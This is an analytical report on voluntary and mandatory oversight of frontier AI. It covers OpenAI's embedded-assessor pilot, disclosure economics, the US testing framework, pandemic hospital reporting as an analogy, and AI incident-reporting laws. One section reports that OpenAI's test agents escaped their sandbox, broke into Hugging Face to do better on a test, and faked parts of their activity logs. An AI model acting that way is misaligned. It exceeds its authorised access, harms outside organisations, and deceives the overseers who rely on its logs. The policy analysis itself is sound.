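OpenAI's programme is more restricted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Amodei's offer. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in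 OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work.

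OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask the assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already listed time to fix problems before publication among its principles for assessors. Security researchers commonly give software makers time for repairs, which makes sense when a finding would help an attacker. There is less reason to delay publishing a finding about the company's own conduct.

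The detailed terms vary. OpenAI, for example, may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unflattering. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms for six weeks of work starting in early December. OpenAI covers computing costs but does not pay Transluce, and it must approve the staff who take part. They will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about such models, which governments know least about. The complete report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and officials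 will see only the public version unless OpenAI gives them more.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". AI safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz was glad the programme was happening, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

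The assessors won the right to describe the limits on their work, and Apollo soon used it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. An official who reads Apollo's eventual report will at least know that a missing finding doesn't mean Apollo checked and found no problem.

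### When silence counts as bad news

All of these arrangements are voluntary. An argument from economics suggests that nearly all companies would take part anyway, including those with something to hide. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) showed that if buyers treat silence as a bad sign, sellers will reveal what they know even if no law requires it.

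Suppose five AI companies have tested their models' safety on a scale from 0 to 100 and scored 90, 80, 40, 30 and 20. An official knows the five scores but not which company got which. Each company can prove its score at no cost, and each wants the official to think as well of its model as possible.

If nobody discloses, the official has to assume that every model has the average score, 52. The companies with 90 and 80 can improve on that by publishing, so they do. The official now knows that the three silent companies have 40, 30 and 20 and puts each of them at 30. That is too low for the company with 40, so it publishes too. The official then puts the remaining two at 25, so the company with 30 publishes. Only the company with 20 is left, and the official can work out its score even if it stays silent.

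The argument fails if the official cannot check the scores, because all five companies can then claim 90. She learns nothing from the claims and goes back to assuming 52 for everyone. The company that really has 90 loses the most, so it has a reason to invite in an evaluator that officials trust.

The pressure to disclose also weakens if disclosure harms the company. Suppose publishing is as bad for a company as losing 20 points, because it takes up engineers' time or gives secrets away to rivals. The companies with 90 and 80 still publish, since they end up with the equivalent of 70 and 60. The company with 40 would end up with only 20, so it prefers to stay silent and be taken for a 30. The official can no longer tell the bottom three apart, and the worst of them looks better than it is. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence, that it could speed up other developers, is a harm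 of this sort.

A third problem is that a company can hide a bad score when outsiders do not know whether it ran the test, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose ten companies would score 90, 80, 40, 30 or 20 on a safety test, two at each level, and only one of each pair has run it. The companies that scored 90 and 80 publish. The other eight stay silent, five because they have no score to publish and three because they are hiding scores of 40, 30 and 20. The five untested companies would average 52, which brings the average for all eight to about 44. The official therefore assumes each silent company would score about 44, so even the company with 40 does better by saying nothing.

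This is close to the real situation with models that companies use only internally. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists, let alone which tests its developer has run.

The same capability result can worry regulators and attract customers. A model that breaks into a well-defended network for $168 is dangerous but also very capable, and OpenAI announced the "Critical" rating itself. Companies are probably slower to volunteer findings with no commercial appeal, such as gaps in their own monitoring.

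A company must also face some consequence for withholding information. Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without the British institute's test because the institute had no power to stop it. Officials also could not easily interpret the decision as a sign of trouble, since Anthropic had let METR examine the same model and may have preferred that tester.

### The American framework of June 2026

In the United States, refusing to share became much riskier in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technology may go to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July.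 OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts these events and describes the result as licensing in practice.

When CAISI signed its new agreements in May, The Next Web wrote that the government had little leverage, because companies would cooperate to avoid new laws and an administration that preferred light regulation could not easily threaten any. The export-control action showed that the government had leverage without new laws. It was also the second blow to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

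Sharing under the framework is still legally voluntary. But a company deciding whether to hand over its next model knows that CAISI belongs to the same department that took a competitor's best models off the market. If the company refuses, it can no longer count on being free to release the model, so its choice is much less free than the one the mobile operators had in 2020.

There is a serious case for informal arrangements, because a law that specifies a threshold or a test may be out of date before it takes effect. Officials and developers can instead change what they test from one model to the next. Companies have already given CAISI unreleased models and versions without safeguards, kinds of access that a legislature might have struggled to define in advance. Officials can also act quickly when a model worries them, whereas Congress would not have passed a law within weeks of the announcement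 of Claude Mythos Preview. And Anthropic's models were off the market for less than three weeks, which is mild compared with a ban.

The case against the framework is that companies face something like a licence without the usual protections. A licensing law would normally set out what a company must show, who decides, how long the decision may take and how to appeal. The public cannot see whether the framework covers any of this, so developers have no public standard to work to. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials could also treat a company they dislike more harshly than its rivals, and outsiders would find it hard to prove. Just Security described one of the companies in the spring as "openly at odds" with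 the government, which makes this worry plausible.

Just Security would give regulators a legal power to test a model before release and to pause the release if the model's capabilities exceeded predefined thresholds. Developers could still train and test freely, and the regulator would intervene only when they wanted to make a model widely available. Just Security compares this to bank stress tests. Such a law would be slower to change than the framework, and setting the thresholds would be hard when a network that testers expected to last is breached on the first attempt. But companies would know what was required of them, and a court could review the regulator's decision.

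The secrecy is the hardest part of the American arrangement to defend, because the government doesn't need it to stay flexible. The British institute needs companies' consent for every test, yet it publishes its testing conditions and has disclosed its own setup error. The US government could publish its current criteria, a list of the models it has tested and its reasons for any withdrawal, and still change the criteria later.

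The framework also leaves officials uninformed about models that a company never releases, because it provides access up to 30 days before a release. More openness would not close this gap. Pressure may give the government more models to test, but it also strengthens developers' motive to test less themselves, since a bad result could now prevent a launch.

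## Mandatory reporting in the pandemic: hospital data

When COVID-19 reached the United States, the federal government had no complete national count of occupied hospital beds. The figures were spread across more than 6,000 hospitals. In March 2020 the government asked hospitals to report every day, and in August it announced that it could stop paying those that didn't.

### From a request to a condition of payment

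The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, already ran a reporting system that most hospitals knew, the National Healthcare Safety Network, which tracks infections that patients catch in hospital. On 27 March 2020 the CDC added a form with 13 questions about beds, ventilators and COVID-19 patients, and two days later Vice President Mike Pence asked hospitals to fill it in. CDC staff had tested the form and written detailed definitions, as Sapiano, Dudeck and colleagues explain in *Impact of coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) on US Hospitals and Patients* (2021).

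The CDC's parent agency, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), launched a broader system called HHS Protect on 10 April, which combined pandemic data from more than 200 sources. GAO's *COVID-19 HHS's Collection of Hospital Capacity Data* (2021), a review by Congress's audit office, lists five ways in which a hospital's figures could reach HHS. The hospital could submit them through the CDC's network or through a new platform run by TeleTracking, a private company with a $10.2 million federal contract. It could also have its software supplier send them, publish them on its own website in a standard format, or have its state or the state's hospital association report them.

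In a memo dated 10 July, HHS told hospitals to stop using the CDC's network, and on 15 July it removed that option. HHS officials later told GAO that the CDC's data had been incomplete. They also said that the White House had given the CDC four days to add questions about remdesivir, a COVID-19 drug, and that the CDC had asked for longer because of the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995. Under that law, a federal agency generally may not collect information from more than ten members of the public until it has taken steps such as asking for comments on the burden. HHS, the CDC's parent department, began asking hospitals about remdesivir through the remaining channels on 15 July but did not seek comments on the burden until September. A government that expects to need new questions in an emergency would do better to decide beforehand how officials can add them.

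Reporting was already not fully voluntary in July, when HHS warned in its guidance that a failure to report could affect a state's supply of remdesivir, according to Michigan Public's *COVID-19 Hospital Data System That Bypasses CDC Plagued By Delays, Inaccuracies*. On 25 August, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, issued a rule that took effect on 2 September. It made daily reporting a condition of participation, which is a requirement hospitals must meet to be paid by the two programmes.

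Medicare insures people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, while Medicaid covers people on low incomes. A hospital that lost both would have to turn away many of its patients or treat them without payment, and few could do that for long. The threat applied to nearly every hospital in the country. The agency could also make it quickly, because it could change its conditions of payment without a new act of Congress.

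The threat was much harder to carry out, because closing the only hospital in a rural county would hurt the people the data were supposed to protect. Seema Verma, who ran the agency, called termination "the only sanction at our disposal". HFMA's *Hospitals to lose Medicare, Medicaid access in 14 weeks* (2020), from an association of hospital finance staff, describes the process. The agency began sending letters on 7 October to tell hospitals whether they complied. Those that didn't would get a second letter after three weeks, then four weekly notices starting three weeks after that. Termination would follow 30 days after the last notice, so no hospital could lose its funding before January 2021.

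Hospital associations objected. Rick Pollack, president of the American Hospital Association, complained that the government had issued the rule in final form without consulting anyone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals risk losing CMS payment for not reporting COVID-19 data to HHS*. Chip Kahn of the Federation of American Hospitals called the rule "sledgehammer enforcement" that would take time and money away from patients. A fine for each missed report would have been easier to impose than a loss of CMS payment on a hospital that failed to report on weekends.

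### How many hospitals reported

Officials, hospitals and CDC staff gave very different figures for how many hospitals were reporting. HHS defended the July switch by saying the CDC's system had data from only 85% of hospitals. Sapiano and colleagues, most of whom worked at the CDC, give lower figures for the same system.

| When | Share reporting | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
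| June to mid-July 2020 | 54% | Hospitals that reported to the CDC on an average of at least five days a week | Sapiano and colleagues |
| Up to 14 July 2020 | 73% | Hospitals that reported to the CDC at least once | Sapiano and colleagues |
| Mid-July 2020 | 85% | Hospitals that "provided data" to the CDC, over an unstated period | HHS spokesman, in Michigan Public |
| 30 July 2020 | 92% | Hospitals that reported anything to HHS in the past week, excluding some types | HHS data, in Michigan Public |
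| Late August 2020 | About 94% | Hospitals that reported COVID-19 information to HHS | American Hospital Association, in Becker's Hospital Review |
| Early October 2020 | 98% weekly, 86% daily | Hospitals that reported at least some of the data | White House coordinator, in HFMA |
| November 2020 | Over 80% | Hospitals that reported capacity data to HHS Protect | HHS officials, in GAO |
| June 2021 | At least 95% in 48 states | Hospitals that reported some capacity data | GAO |

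Most of the conflict probably comes from differences in what counts as reporting and which hospitals are on the list. Suppose a state has ten hospitals. Five report every day, four report only on Mondays, and the tenth, a rehabilitation hospital, never reports. Over a week, 90% of the hospitals report, but on Thursday only 50% do. If officials take the rehabilitation hospital off the list, the weekly figure rises to 100% without any new data.

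HHS's July figure left out rehabilitation and veterans' hospitals, which the CDC had included. HHS said it left them out because they treated few COVID-19 patients. That is a reasonable choice for planning, but it makes the 92% look like a bigger improvement than it was. The American Hospital Association also helped HHS remove closed hospitals from its list and find reports that hospitals had sent but HHS had not received. Both steps raised the percentage without any hospital changing how it reported.

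Deborah Birx, the White House coordinator, gave the most useful figures because she separated weekly from daily reporting. She said that since HHS had first asked for some of the data, the share of hospitals reporting weekly had risen from 86% to 98%, and the share reporting daily from 61% to 86%. The 85% that HHS quoted in July therefore looks like a weekly figure. It may be higher than the CDC's 73% because HHS used a shorter list or counted reports sent through other channels. The November figure of "over 80 percent" is probably a daily one, so it need not mean that reporting fell after the rule.

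The rule can explain only a few percentage points of weekly reporting, since 92% to 94% of hospitals were already reporting something each week before it took effect. It may have had a larger effect on daily reporting, which rose by 25 points. But Birx gave no starting date for that rise, so some of it probably came before September, when the remdesivir warning may already have been influencing hospitals. The rule also applied to all hospitals at once, so there is no similar group of exempt hospitals for comparison.

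Influenza gives a second comparison. HHS began asking hospitals to report flu cases in December 2020 and required them to report flu admissions from February 2022. Wadsworth and Niemi (2024), in *Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy*, describe reporting as widespread since then. They needed such data to forecast flu seasons but do not measure how much the requirement increased reporting.

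The rule also let officials check each hospital's reports against a fixed list of required fields. HHS's *COVID-19 Hospital Data Coverage Report* published the share of those fields that each hospital had filled in over the past week and the number of days on which it had completed them all. A hospital that sent a single figure on one day of the week could no longer be counted as reporting fully.

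### What incomplete data could show

The CDC could follow the national trend without reports from every hospital. Each day, its staff used data from hospitals that had reported on at least five of the surrounding seven days. They estimated the few missing answers and weighted each hospital to account for similar ones that had not reported. For example, if 40 of a state's 60 large hospitals had reported, each would count as 1.5 hospitals.

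This method estimated that 62,880 COVID-19 patients were in hospital nationwide on 10 July 2020, with a margin of error of about 5%. It also detected the rise in the South and Southwest that began in mid-June, even though only about half of hospitals were reporting consistently. Sapiano and colleagues were describing their own system, and they acknowledge that nobody had validated the data. Still, their results weaken the claim that the government had to abandon the CDC's network because its coverage was too low.

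The estimates were much less precise for individual states. New York's estimate peaked at 15,517 patients, with a plausible range of about 11,200 to 19,900. Several states had so few reports that the CDC could not publish state estimates until late April. Weighting also cannot identify which hospital is about to run out of ventilators, so officials who send supplies to particular hospitals need reports from nearly all of them. The method would also fail for frontier AI, because there are too few developers, and they are too different, for one to represent another.

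### Unclear questions and extra work

The CDC's 13 questions had become 116 by June 2021, some of them optional. As needs changed, HHS kept adding items, including stocks of new drugs, flu cases and staff vaccinations. Hospitals had to adapt their systems each time, and at first they got too little notice.

One state and one hospital association told GAO that HHS Protect started without a data dictionary, a document that defines each item. Officials in one state said that 80% of the questions they got from hospitals were about definitions, such as what counted as an intensive-care bed. The definition could change how full a hospital appeared. For example, a hospital with 20 intensive-care beds might convert ten ordinary beds during a surge and then have 24 patients in intensive care. It would be at 120% of capacity if it reported 20 beds, and at 80% if it reported 30. HHS began holding monthly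 online sessions to explain the definition in November 2020, seven months after the launch.

The July switch produced visible errors. The CDC's last estimate for Arizona had 3,205 COVID-19 patients filling 24% of the state's hospital beds, while HHS's first comparable figures showed 82 fewer patients filling 42% of them. Rhode Island appeared to have more patients than beds. For 30 July, Colorado counted 341 COVID-19 patients and HHS counted 491. The CDC had checked figures before publishing them, but analysts told NPR that HHS seemed to post them as they arrived. HHS had promised several updates a day, but two weeks after the switch it said it would update its estimates only once a week.

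HHS blamed some of the errors on hospitals' difficulty in changing systems and said it was fixing them. Its later checks caught impossible values, such as negative numbers, but would probably have missed a plausible but wrong number. Members of the public pointed out some mistakes.

Officials estimated that reporting took a hospital 1.5 hours a day, or more than three million hours a year across 6,000 hospitals. HHS put the cost at over $212 million a year. Hospitals and software suppliers replied that the estimate was too low, partly because the answers often came from several departments. Small and rural hospitals had the most trouble, since some had nobody to file a report on weekends.

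Some questions also did not match how hospitals worked. Many hospitals belong to groups that buy and store protective equipment centrally. A hospital in such a group could truthfully report few masks on site even when its group had plenty in a warehouse.

### What officials did with the figures

HHS first used the data to distribute remdesivir. By the end of the scheme in September 2020, each state's allocation depended on its share of the country's confirmed and suspected COVID-19 hospital patients over seven days. This gave hospitals a good reason to report, since leaving patients out could reduce their state's supply, but it also gave them a reason to count suspected cases generously.

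From October 2020, teams from several federal agencies searched the reports for shortages of beds, staff and equipment, and contacted states to check what they found. By June 2021 they had flagged about 2,600 shortages. States resolved about 1,500 of these after the teams alerted them, and about 100 needed federal support, such as medical teams or supplies. The remaining 1,000 or so needed no action.

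Federal help therefore followed about 4% of the flags. The other 96% could still have been useful if they prompted states to act. But the count, which comes from HHS officials, cannot show how many of the 1,500 shortages states would have found and fixed anyway. Officials in one state told GAO that their shortages were over by the time HHS called. Another state said that HHS sometimes identified shortages that did not exist, because it could not see supplies that hospitals shared.

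State officials often had better data of their own. All three states that GAO interviewed used their own data, and one received automatic updates from hospitals every ten minutes. That state asked hospitals how many beds were free, which its officials found more useful than HHS's question about how many were in use. However, GAO had chosen states that were approved to report for their hospitals, so all three would necessarily have had their own data. HHS said, based partly on the number of password reset requests, that at least five other states relied on HHS Protect and that several hundred people used it elsewhere.

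### The lapse and return of the duty in 2024

The government gradually relaxed the duty as the pandemic eased. Hospitals went back to reporting through the CDC's network in December 2022. In May 2023 the government cut the number of required items from 62 to 44, according to Healthcare Dive, and on 1 May 2024 it ended the duty. By then it had stopped or reduced several other kinds of COVID-19 reporting, so hospital admissions and wastewater tests were among the best remaining signs of the virus's spread, according to Axios' *Turning point* (2024).

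The CDC urged hospitals to keep reporting voluntarily, and many did, but Massachusetts dropped out of the national figures. CDC's *Weekly United States Hospitalization Metrics by Jurisdiction* lists the places with no available data in each of the 20 weekly reports from mid-May to late September. Massachusetts is listed in all 20, Minnesota in 18 and West Virginia in seven. A state body or hospital association often reports for many hospitals at once, so a single decision to stop may have removed a whole state's data.

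The list probably understates the loss, because a state could lose many of its hospitals and still appear on it. The CDC also counted a hospital as reporting if it sent a figure on just one day a week. The agency warned that the voluntary figures might not represent all hospitals. It switched to a sample network for its main page on respiratory illness, according to CDC's *Respiratory Illnesses*. The flu part of that network covers selected counties in 14 states, with about 9% of the US population. Such a sample can show whether admissions are rising nationally, but not how full the hospitals are in most cities.

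The reporting duty returned on 1 November 2024, and the missing states reappeared in the data almost at once. The weekly notes in CDC's *Weekly Hospital Respiratory Data (HRD) Metrics By Jurisdiction* from then until June 2026 list only small territories, such as American Samoa and Guam, as missing. These territories were often missing when reporting was voluntary too, so their gaps probably have another cause. The timing of the states' return is strong evidence that the duty caused it.

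Full data took longer to arrive. In its *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2024) for the week ending 2 November, the CDC said it would add hospital admissions "once sufficient data has been collected". It was still waiting for enough data in its report for the week ending 23 November.

Reporting might have fallen further if the duty had ended for good instead of lapsing for six months. Hospitals already had staff and software in place for the reports, and from late August they knew the duty was coming back. By contrast, before November 2024 hospitals had never been required to report admissions for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which can be dangerous for babies and old people, though they could do so voluntarily. So few did that the totals were too low by a factor of perhaps 100, according to *National Healthcare Safety Network Respiratory Hospitalizations*, a guide from Delphi,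 a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University. The same hospitals were sending COVID-19 and flu figures to the same system, so a general unwillingness to report cannot explain the low RSV totals. The largest effect of the 2020 rule may have been to make hospitals set up a reporting routine that many continued when the duty lapsed.

Under the new, lighter duty, hospitals report 48 required items once a week and can give bed counts for a single day instead of every day. CMS's *Updates to the Condition of Participation (CoP) Requirements for Hospitals* (2024), a memo from the Medicare agency, explains that hospitals must also report shortages of staff and supplies, and their stocks of relevant treatments, if the federal, state or local government declares a public health emergency over an infectious disease. In 2020 officials had to invent such questions during the crisis.

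The penalty is still expulsion from Medicare, but the process is now slower. The agency judges reports over 28-day periods and sends up to four warning letters, the last of which gives the hospital 30 more days. A hospital that stopped reporting could therefore keep its Medicare funding for nearly five months.

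## Mandatory reporting of AI incidents

A company that develops AI must file an incident report only after something has gone wrong. If no report arrives, there may have been no incident, or the company may have overlooked one, decided that the law did not cover it, or kept it quiet. By contrast, every American hospital had to report to the government daily, so officials could see which ones had missed a report.

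California's SB 53 was the first American law to require frontier developers to report AI incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU has its own rules. California's law was first seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

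### What the laws require

The three states use the same trigger, a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
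- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

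These thresholds leave out events that officials would want to know about. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, its developer would not have to report the theft unless it caused death or injury. SB 53's whistleblower section defines the same term more broadly, to include thefts that damage property, but that definition only helps determine which employees the section protects.

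The states differ more on deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident. New York allows 72 hours, and under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) that period starts as soon as the developer knows enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it cannot delay the deadline by investigating until it is certain. Illinois also allows 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and its reports go to the state's attorney general as well as its emergency agency.

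The California and New York acts require every company that trains a frontier model to report incidents, but only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to do so. Illinois's maximum fine is $3 million per violation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by Carahsoft, which sells software to governments. Many of the state's requirements begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

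The EU has two sets of rules for reporting serious AI incidents. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report within 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026). Frontier developers must report "without undue delay" under Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025 sets specific deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and a company that does not sign must show that it complies with Article 55 in another way.

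| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident: death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
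| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm |
| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short statement, whether it involved internal use | The same four items | Little more than the date and a brief summary | Under the code, dates, harm, chain of events, model involved and response, with a root-cause analysis to follow |
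| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
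| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call this the first known case of unreleased AI systems carrying out a cyber incident by themselves.

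Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, saying that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for laws to force AI companies to disclose such attacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

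METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation in late August. About 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board, and some 700 of them had joined the attack, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. OpenAI gave the investigators access but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine three things a regulator would want to know: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how badly its security had failed, and how well it had responded.

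California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

OpenAI does not appear to have filed an official incident report in California. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for one. Outsiders cannot check, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The emergency office must produce annual summaries from 1 January 2027, but these will be anonymous and aggregated, so they may not show whether OpenAI filed a report.

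New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, but the European reporting duty was. The event fits the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches well, though OpenAI could argue that the AI Act did not apply to an unreleased model under test. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so the lack of an announcement does not show whether OpenAI reported the event.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

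Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only SB 53's category for deceptive models could apply. The event must meet all of that category's requirements, which Arnold and Llerena go through one at a time.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The agents had got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, but they might have just been using every available means to finish the task, and nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is much stronger evidence of deception because a false log misleads the people monitoring the agents.

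The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation, but it measured hacking ability on a set task in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company. Inviting agents to attack a practice target is also different from inviting them to deceive the people running the test, though OpenAI might reply that a hacking test with the filters off invites this sort of behaviour.

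The last requirement, that the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI models increase the potential consequences of what the models do, and that a break-in with limited financial damage is far removed from mass casualties. But there is a reasonable case that the requirement is met, so a court could decide either way. The requirement concerns risk, not harm already done, and the act's list of routes to catastrophe includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models evading their developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both on a small scale.

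Snow took the narrow view before the August investigation came out. A spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at AI companies. That limit is sensible for a stolen laptop or a leaked customer list, but it is less convincing here, where the company's own models were the attackers.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that SB 53 makes the company decide whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous before it has to report. Officials often need more information to answer those questions, and a report is supposed to supply it. If the company decides the answer is no, officials receive nothing.

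Officials might not have learned much from a report anyway. On SB 53's form, a company gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would need to know about the break-in, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the attack, whether there had been earlier warnings, and what had to change before testing resumed. A company could fill in the form truthfully without providing any of this information.

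OpenAI had not supported SB 53 before Newsom signed it, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. The company wanted the law to apply to models still in training or evaluation, and to cover model behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Such behaviour would include the Hugging Face break-in, but not the theft of a model's weights by people.

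The annual review that SB 53 requires covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not the definition of a critical safety incident, although Newsom's office defended the law as "designed to be updated". In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Legislators were still calling for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards in late October, as Leathley reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026).

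### Why a company might stay silent

Suppose the law clearly covers an incident, but nobody outside the company knows about it. Reporting would cost the company R, which includes the time of its lawyers and engineers and any lawsuits or new rules that follow. If it stays silent, there is a chance p that someone finds out. It would then pay a fine F and suffer an added loss L because it had concealed the incident, for instance when customers leave. A company that cares only about money will report if

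R < p(F + L)

If R = $5 million, p = 0.2 and L = 0, then under SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, silence costs the company an average of 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000. Reporting costs it $5 million, so it stays silent. The fine would have to be $5 million ÷ 0.2, or $25 million, for the two costs to be equal.

Better detection alone would not persuade the company to report, because even if it were certain to be caught, staying silent would cost it only $1 million. The $3 million maximums in New York and Illinois are also too low. The European maximum is 3% of turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, and a one-in-five chance of paying that costs $120 million on average.

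The numbers for R and p are invented, but there are reasons to think p is low for some incidents. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) points out that SB 53 has no systematic check on compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In September 2026, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident from that May, in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website.

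The chance of discovery also depends on who was harmed. Hugging Face found the intruders on its systems and disclosed the attack publicly, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret for long. When an incident stays inside the developer's network, there is no outside victim to reveal it.

The inequality leaves out many factors. L is rarely zero, because a company caught hiding an incident may lose customers and its regulators' trust. But with a $1 million fine and the other numbers unchanged, L would have to exceed $24 million for the company to report. A loss that large is quite possible for a large company that depends on its reputation, but less likely if the public would find the incident hard to understand.

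The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees the incident was reportable. If a court would agree only half the time, the expected fine halves and the break-even fine doubles to $50 million. Vague definitions therefore weaken the penalty, and they also confuse companies that want to comply. A company can report only what it has noticed, so a heavy fine for concealment may encourage it to monitor its models less closely, unless the law also requires monitoring.

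Finally, many people in companies obey the law without calculating the odds. Some would report out of concern for safety, or because they expect colleagues to disclose the incident. SB 53 raises p by forbidding developers from punishing employees responsible for handling such risks if they tell the authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the act. Early disclosure can also benefit a company by letting it explain an incident before others do, which lowers R and may make it negative.

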